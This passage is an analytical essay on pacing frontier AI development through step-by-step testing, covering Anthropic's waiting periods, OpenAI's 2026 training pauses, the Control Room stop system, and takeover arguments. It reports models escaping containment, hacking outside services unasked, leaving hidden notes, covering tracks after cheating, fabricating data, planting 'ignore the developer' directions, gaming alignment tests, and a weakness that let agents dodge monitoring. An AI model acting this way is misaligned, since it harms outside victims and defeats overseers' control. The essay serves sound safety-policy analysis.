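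Suppose a policy had set its margin at six months of normal progress, or 6.8 points. A step of 8 points could have crossed that margin even if the tests before and after it were both on time. A developer chooses the training run and finds out the score afterwards, so testing on schedule limits how long a large step goes unnoticed but doesn't make the step smaller.

It is harder to say whether Mythos Preview was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later, was only about 1 point above the old trend line. Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up also depended heavily on which model it treated as the start of the new trend. It estimated that progress was 1.86 times faster if the trend began with Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times faster if it began with Opus 4.6.

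Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published the same month, found a speed-up in three of four measures. Models trained to reason at length were improving two to three times faster than other models. There was no speed-up on the fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. The other three are weighted towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on them directly, so the speed-up may not be general. Still, if the rate of progress does double, a margin meant to last six months will last only three.

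### Measurements that get worse near the limit

For Mythos Preview, METR estimated a time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time) of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every three or four months, the interval covers eight to eleven months of progress, which is more than the step METR was trying to measure.

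The estimate is so imprecise because testers learn most from tasks that a model sometimes fails, and few of their tasks are long enough for that. Making more is slow, since a 55-hour task takes a skilled person about seven working days. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. On NASA's test wing, predictions from damping became more accurate as the aircraft approached flutter, whereas time-horizon estimates have so far become less accurate as models have become more capable.

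### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

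Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluators with access similar to employees', coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model for that purpose, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic itself would wait 14 days, as an experiment, after training each model that advanced the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time.

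Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean call such a wait a deployment lag in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026). With a lag of three months, a company may do AI research only with models that are at least three months old, or with newer ones that are no more capable. They contrast this with a freeze, which bars any model above a fixed level of capability from AI research. Under a lag, the permitted level rises as models complete their wait.

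Someone has to check that a company keeps to a lag. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies log all their computing and that an outside auditor verify the totals. For internal use of a model, the log would record which model ran, when, and which research jobs it started. An auditor could then look for models that were put to work on AI research too early. Dean and Larsen's main proposal is instead to cap the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable, which is 64 per cent in their example of a company without a cap.

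These are estimates of how much time each policy would gain:

| Policy | Source | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all office work |
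| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Lifland | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for capability research | Larsen and Dean | About a year to an "intelligence explosion" |

The first set of figures comes from Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and the second from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). Gould and Bostock explain that the gain is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They used a model built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation. Larsen and Dean expect even the year gained from their cap to be too short, and would use it to set up something more durable.

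Anthropic's offer looks no better under a simpler calculation. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that there will be six more generations of models before humans lose control, and that no progress is made during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days, whereas Amodei had written in September about gaining an extra year or two.

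### Which harms a wait could reveal

Testers can also learn from a wait, as in a drug trial, and AI developers can learn more in the same time by running many copies of a model at once. Suppose a model does something dangerous at random, on average once per year of continuous work. One copy running for 14 days would have about a 4 per cent chance of showing the fault, while a thousand copies would show it 38 times on average over the same period. A drug company would have to give a drug to a thousand people to get that much evidence as quickly.

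Testing more copies of a model doesn't help if the fault depends on something the tests leave out. If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, a thousand copies of it will do the same. Some problems also appear only after time has passed outside the laboratory, such as an attack that takes criminals two months to work out. A 14-day wait would miss that attack, and a 60-day wait might catch it only if people outside the company were already using the model.

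Amodei worries most that a model could introduce a flaw into its successor. A wait of this kind may not reveal that harm, because the flaw can't be seen until the model has helped to build a successor. Similarly, single doses in the Rennes trial could not reveal the effect of repeated doses. The equivalent of sentinel dosing would be to let a new model help build one small successor, examine that successor closely, and only then use the new model more widely.

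Reviewers also need time. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models up to 15 July. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, 113 days after that cutoff, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low. A 90-day wait starting on 15 July would have ended on 13 October, before the review came out. The system card for Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated 9 November, four days after the outside review of the previous step.

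### A threshold met in advance

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns this use of AI in AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend looks likely to bring even greater acceleration.

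Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show how quickly its assessment changed. On 26 October 2026, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, it published a system card in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace and the models it expected to build rather than the results of its existing models.

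The policy allows Anthropic to act on a forecast, because the threshold counts as met when it observes *or expects* a doubling in the rate of progress. There is a good case for doing so. If progress doubled from 13.6 points a year, a new model would be only 3.4 points above the old trend after three months. Epoch AI's ranges for individual models are five or six points wide, so a gap of that size could easily be noise. By the time the gap was clear, the faster research would have been under way for months.

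Outsiders disagree about whether the doubling had already happened. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's central estimate as about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not part of the project, concluded from METR's report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

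The cause of the acceleration matters too, since faster progress from extra chips alone would not count. METR attributes 80 per cent of it to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, using a formula in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute stayed fixed, AI would have to multiply the researchers' labour 3.5-fold to double progress. If the company also doubled its research compute, doubling the labour would be enough. Tadepalli's argument weakens the claim that AI did most of the work, but a share somewhat below half could still be the "substantial part" that the policy requires.

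Readers can't settle this from the public evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the November decision relied on.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. As Zinner describes the policy, the company plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone.

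## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026 and who may stop an AI training run

Anthropic could meet its threshold for AI research without having to stop. OpenAI had promised more in its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it first published in 2023, and in the summer of 2026 it had to act on that promise. In July, some of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In early August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in tests of cyberattack ability that OpenAI thought it might have reached the framework's highest level, Critical. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

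According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the framework committed the company to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a looser requirement, to slow down until the right safeguards were in place. What OpenAI did was closer to the second description:

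| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI shuts down a service used for training, then restores it with restrictions. Some reinforcement learning stops for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses Astra work that falls short of new security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the two-week pause and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
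| 28 August | The large run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI judges that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are good enough for release |
| 20 September | A research model reaches the internet, and OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models |
| 1 October | Training resumes |

### The August pause

The two-week pause was apparently over by the time OpenAI announced it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and product work continued. Before going ahead with the largest run, the company wanted to test its safeguards on smaller runs and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

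OpenAI acted on 7 August without proof that Astra was dangerous. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. The G650 team did the opposite when it explained away a possible stall.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later formally classified Astra as Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient. The main evidence on the model's behaviour came from a test, based on the July incident, that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. Sol refused 59 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 per cent, which left about one in twelve for OpenAI's other filters to catch. Customers were using Astra by 11 September,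 five weeks after the first warning.

The restrictions on Astra hardly slowed OpenAI's research as a whole. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the week after 7 August, while that assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, making up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the combined computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Moving computing power to other models is reasonable if the danger lay in Astra itself, much as a company can halt one drug trial and continue with others, but it did little to address worries about the overall pace of AI development.

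### The September pause

On 20 September, an internal research model reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be closed. Monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the model first got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). But the automatic stop failed, and staff shut the run down themselves roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

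OpenAI had announced a rule for such cases a month earlier. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. If the September alert was of this kind, stopping took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

This pause was broader than the one in August. It covered training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools. ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies use OpenAI's models kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

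TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that its fixes worked and finish more tests in which it attacked its own defences. It also abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one. In the tests, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed on 1 October with no internet access.

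OpenAI set these conditions and decided for itself that it had met them. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks afterwards. The day before, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked this. In a European drug trial, by contrast, the regulator and ethics committee normally have to approve a restart.

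### Safety cases, reviews and the 35-second halt

Three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, which is a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Unlike a stopping rule, which lets a run continue until something goes wrong, a safety case requires the developer to show in advance why continuing should be safe.

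OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. An engineer can base much of the argument that a new aircraft is safe on known physics, but new behaviour may appear at each level of AI capability, so evidence from one model may not apply to the next. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigations.

In November, OpenAI set out separate protections for three stages of a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes closed environments during research, testing and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model, and safeguards against misuse after release. A model needs a review before moving to the next stage. A training job should stop automatically if the model reaches the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

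The company also built a central system for stopping research jobs, called Control Room. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains how it works:

1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the system checks whether it still has permission and refuses the request.

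The halt takes up to 35 seconds because the system stores permissions temporarily instead of checking them each time. OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the system refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes this refusal as deliberate.

The 35 seconds start when a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job. In September, it took 12 minutes to raise the alert and about 150 more to stop the run. With Control Room, an automatic stop would have ended the run about 13 minutes after the model first got online. If staff had used the full half-hour to investigate first, the run would have ended after about 43 minutes. Control Room fixes the longest delay, but most of the remaining time would go to noticing the problem and deciding what to do. A halt also can't undo what a model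 has already done on someone else's computer.

### Who decides inside the companies

OpenAI's announcements describe the pauses as company decisions and do not name the person who ordered them. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of staff makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final go/no-go decision, which the board can reverse. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release that the framework would allow, under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025. The August rule gives some of this authority to the teams on call, who are expected to pause a run without waiting for the chief executive.

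Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide together whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision before going ahead. The officer also approves relevant training decisions and receives reports from staff who think the company is breaking the policy.

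Requiring a second person to agree is a useful check, but not an independent one. When Anthropic published that version, it gave the post to Kaplan, who, like Gulfstream's lead flight test engineer, had a stake in the programme's success.

The trust is more independent, because its members are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. According to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's stock market filing, the trust elects a majority of the board. The trustees could therefore change who runs the company if they thought the management was reckless. That would be a slow way to stop a training run, and the trustees would have to know about the problem first.

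### What outsiders can block

Outside evaluators such as METR can publish what they find, but they cannot stop a run or a release, and they depend on the companies for access. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's abilities, but it did not promise to wait for their approval.

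The US government reviews new models under a voluntary process. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* notes that the details are not public, so outsiders can't tell what happens if a reviewer objects. After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a rival Senate bill that would leave control of the kill switch with the companies. That month, California's governor ordered officials to work towards a kill switch for frontier models and to check regularly that it works.

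California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but doesn't let the state halt a training run. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine a company that refuses. That power applies to models on the market, but the September incident happened during training.

OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). But companies that agree to slow down together may face legal trouble. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow development had already helped prompt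 an antitrust lawsuit.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, eight days after training resumed, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

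The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company that trains powerful models has good reason to protect sensitive information, but an evaluator needs some of it to do useful work. Staff who can't tell what they are allowed to share might keep a concern to themselves, even if OpenAI applied its policy fairly. That would weaken the August rule, which depends on employees being willing to interrupt expensive training when they are unsure. After the G650 crash, the guidance for flight-test teams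 was that anyone should be able to stop a test without fear of punishment.

Employees can also put pressure on a company by leaving. Several senior people in safety roles had left OpenAI by August. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

### Were the pauses early enough and long enough?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. To her, pacing means giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether by choice or because it must. Freedman also considered the effort genuine, but thought its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned.

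Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a similar pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after someone accidentally left them with internet access. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic responded by suspending non-essential training and moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, so the two companies' actions differed less than their statements suggested.

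The case that OpenAI acted too late rests on events before July. Its staff later disclosed that the agents had worked together for months before the Hugging Face attack, leaving each other notes that employees didn't know about. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". In June, an OpenAI agent also got past restrictions on an Australian government website, and the authorities learned of it only in September. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Better monitoring might have given the company reason to pause before any model attacked Hugging Face.

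Astra is the best evidence that the method can work. OpenAI restricted Astra because of a test result, before the model was known to have harmed anyone, and strengthened its safeguards before release. Both the July and September pauses came after models had reached outside systems.

It is less clear that the August pause was too short. The September incident, 23 days after the large run restarted, showed that the new protections were incomplete, but two more weeks would have helped only if OpenAI had used them to find the remaining faults. Staff could look for one of these faults, the failure of the automatic stop, by triggering an alert on a harmless run and timing how long the run took to end.

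## Arguments for and against treating AI development like a flight test or a drug trial

AI companies compare their work with older industries. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that AI at its current stage was most like cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He proposed a regulator modelled on the FAA. Independent testers would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the model's release.

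That resembles the certificate an airliner needs before it carries passengers. Envelope expansion and first-in-human trials come earlier, and Amodei's essay does not discuss raising capability in steps. It mentions dose selection only as something AI could improve, so that drug trials need to test fewer doses. Amodei also thinks the aircraft analogy may stop holding, perhaps soon, if AI systems become more like nuclear material that people could turn into weapons.

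In September, OpenAI took aviation's safety cases as a model but doubted that AI developers could make theirs as rigorous. One difficulty is that a safety case applies to a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), while a general-purpose model has no single context. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety standards begin with a product's intended use, while an AI model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

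### What steps offer

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, made a general case for thresholds in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they are not. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about the danger can accept the same rule, because it gives those who expect such a model next year a commitment in time and requires little of those who expect none for twenty years. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that set similar conditions for halting development as well as release.

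A rule written early can also be wrong. Amodei warns, from experience with Anthropic's own policy, that requirements of little value can take up 95 per cent of the compliance work while the rules omit some of the biggest risks. Drug trials avoid part of this problem because their stopping rules cover any serious adverse event, including kinds of harm nobody predicted, whereas an AI policy's list of dangerous abilities covers only those its writers thought of.

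Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who supported such policies, guessed in 2023 that a very good one could reduce the risk about tenfold. He expected clear signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before a catastrophe, the same assumption flutter teams make about damping. He also thought a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further. By September 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) cited him among the researchers who wanted to slow AI development soon.

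Taking a step can provide evidence that no calculation could, but a model's record can still look better than it is. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, says that METR would have been less confident in the model's safety without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. But nobody yet knew that, during a test in January 2026, an early version of the same model had gained unauthorised access to somebody else's real computer systems. Anthropic discovered this only in August, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had already searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents, but had left out the relevant ones. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, then found nothing else as serious.

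Failures at low levels are also easier to survive. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a model that could not find some earnings data, searched public code for leaked access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts and finally made up the figures. OpenAI responded to the six incidents with a reporting procedure that allows six business days for cases ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Like Yeager's elevator failure at Mach 0.94, these incidents exposed faults while people could still correct them.

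### The first system that could take over

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that this method fails at the most important step. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has roughly four premises:

1. Some AI system will eventually be able to take control of the world from people, who could not take it back.
2. Developers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to do this.
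3. Methods that work on weak systems may fail on a system that has more options and understands its situation better.
4. Developers do not understand their models well enough to know in advance which methods will fail.

If all four are true, the first system that could take over is also the first real test of the safety methods, and nobody gets a second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on Earth but can't bring the probe back for repair if something breaks unexpectedly in space.

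Smaller steps would not solve this problem, because a system able to defeat its developers would have a reason to hide that ability until it could use it. The developers might then get no warning before the disaster.

However, people sometimes get dangerous things right the first time. The X-59 landed safely after its first flight at Mach 1.4. Its engineers had wind-tunnel data and a tested theory of how air behaves at that speed. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion therefore depends heavily on their claim that AI developers have no comparable understanding.

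In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed that people have to succeed on the first critical attempt, but not that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. He argued that researchers can study small-scale versions of the failures they fear and find out which methods catch them. He thought the bigger difficulty was institutional, because nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it builds the next model. His point about small-scale experiments is a good reply to the claim that tests on weak systems are useless, but nobody has been able to measure how much of what researchers learn from them will still apply to a much stronger system.

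A related reply is that some AI system will probably try to take over too early and fail. Suppose that four successive models would have a 1, 5, 20 and 60 per cent chance of succeeding if they tried. If every model tries, the first has a 99 per cent chance of failing and giving the developers an unmistakable warning. If a model tries only when it is more likely to succeed than fail, the first three do not try, and the fourth has a 60 per cent chance of taking over.

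This reply depends on weak models being reckless, and so far some have been. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI's models left instructions for their future selves to cover their tracks after cheating, and that an unreleased model included in its own summaries directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. These models were apparently trying to complete tasks rather than gain power, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about a takeover. Developers also train models not to repeat the misbehaviour they catch. If this training removes clumsy misbehaviour but leaves the careful kind, the warnings will stop while the danger remains. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether models score well on alignment tests because they behave well or because training taught them to game the tests.

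Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the first premise. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that the danger depends on how much power people give a system, as well as on its capability, so restricted access, monitoring and fail-safes could keep even a very capable system under control. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they seek a middle ground between researchers who treat this year's incidents as a crisis of alignment and the cybersecurity community, where many experts think that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. The security experts' view supports the argument that people can limit what a model is able to do. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face got onto the internet by breaking through such restrictions, so a model's power depends partly on its capability.

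The argument from the first dangerous system shows that a series of harmless models is poor evidence that a model able to take over would be harmless. A developer would also need to explain why the earlier models were harmless and why that reason would still apply. The argument does not prove that disaster will follow, because its third premise is only that methods *may* fail.

### When the evidence expires

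In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their evidence was limited to Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither.

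A simple calculation shows why the reason for a low rating matters:

risk = *c* × *m* × *f*

Here *c* is the chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, *m* is the chance that it would try if it could, and *f* is the chance that the safeguards would then fail. If *c* is 1 per cent, the risk can't exceed 1 per cent, even if the reviewers know nothing about *m* and *f*. Suppose the next model behaves no worse but is more capable, and *c* rises to 50 per cent. The reviewers can now promise only that the risk is no more than 50 per cent. To show that it is lower, they need evidence about *m* or *f*, which they didn't need before.

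The same would have been true of a much lower first dose of TGN1412. At 0.0001 mg/kg, the drug would have bound about 1 per cent of its receptors. If the volunteers had stayed well, that would have shown that this dose was too small to hurt them, but it would have provided almost no evidence about whether 0.1 mg/kg was safe.

Anthropic has partly relied on evidence from one level to judge the next. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, including Karnofsky, 2025) rated the risk from that summer's models as very low. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it argued that the rating would also apply to future models within a stated scope. The rating has since risen to "low", according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)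 still used experience with earlier models as one argument that the new ones were unlikely to have severe hidden faults, but listed as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Experience with an earlier version is useful in aviation too, but engineers clear an aircraft for flutter in a particular configuration. If they add a fuel tank under the wing, they know that the mass and stiffness have changed and that they need to check the vibration frequencies again. AI developers know that a new model is different, but not which differences invalidate the old evidence.

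### Harm outside the test

Any harm from a drug in a first-in-human trial normally falls on people who agreed to take it, but an AI model under test can harm people who have never heard of the test. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic also found four incidents in its own records, in which the internet connection was accidental and the model had been told that it was in a simulation.

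Flight testers reduce the danger to bystanders by flying over deserts or the sea. Some drug trials also have to protect people outside the trial. In 2017, the University of Antwerp tested two new polio vaccines that contained live, weakened virus. The 30 volunteers could have passed the virus to other people, so the university housed them for four weeks in a closed village made of containers.

AI developers can use the same remedy, and the UK institute no longer turns on internet access by default. But unlike a weakened virus, a model may look for a way out of its test environment if that would help it finish its task. A more capable model may also defeat a barrier that contained the previous one, so developers have to test the barrier again at each step.

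### Copies are not separate volunteers

Six volunteers in a cohort have different bodies, so if one of them is unusually sensitive to a drug, the others may not be. A thousand copies of a model have the same parameters and tend to share the same faults. Statisticians deal with a similar problem when they test a treatment on whole villages, where neighbours resemble each other. If *n* subjects have an average correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as

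*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With a thousand copies and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. A million copies would still count as about ten, because the total can never exceed 1/*ρ*. The true correlation depends on the fault and on how varied the tests are, and it could be close to one for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

Copies of an AI model can also affect each other's results, whereas one volunteer's side effects in a drug trial do not make another volunteer ill. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI's models used an internal software store as a message board to exchange requests and answers between training samples that were supposed to be separate.

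Aircraft of the same type share faults too. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, regulators around the world grounded the whole type. This similarity can help, because people can learn something about every copy from one failure and can fix them all with one repair. But because the copies are alike, AI developers should count different kinds of test rather than the number of copies that passed.

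### Little theory linking one level to the next

Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on the risks of frontier AI, partly because the technology changes so quickly. Some abilities also appear over a short stretch of training. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models became much better at picking up patterns from their prompts early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. For a model of fixed size, that is a doubling of the training computation, so such an ability could develop entirely within one of the fourfold steps in Anthropic's first policy.

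The X-1 team faced the same problem in 1947, when Yeager flew faster than wind tunnels could reliably test, and they responded by taking small steps. Drug developers still have no general theory that predicts harm from dose, so they start with low doses. The lack of a theory is therefore a reason to take smaller steps and measure more, rather than to abandon the step-by-step approach.

AI developers will find that advice harder to follow. A doctor can halve a dose, but a developer who halves the computation for a training run may still get a large jump in ability from a better algorithm. Cotra thinks it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could be even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve their successors will suddenly produce far more powerful ones. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence, so that other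 scientists can judge it and start developing standards.

### Rivals do not wait

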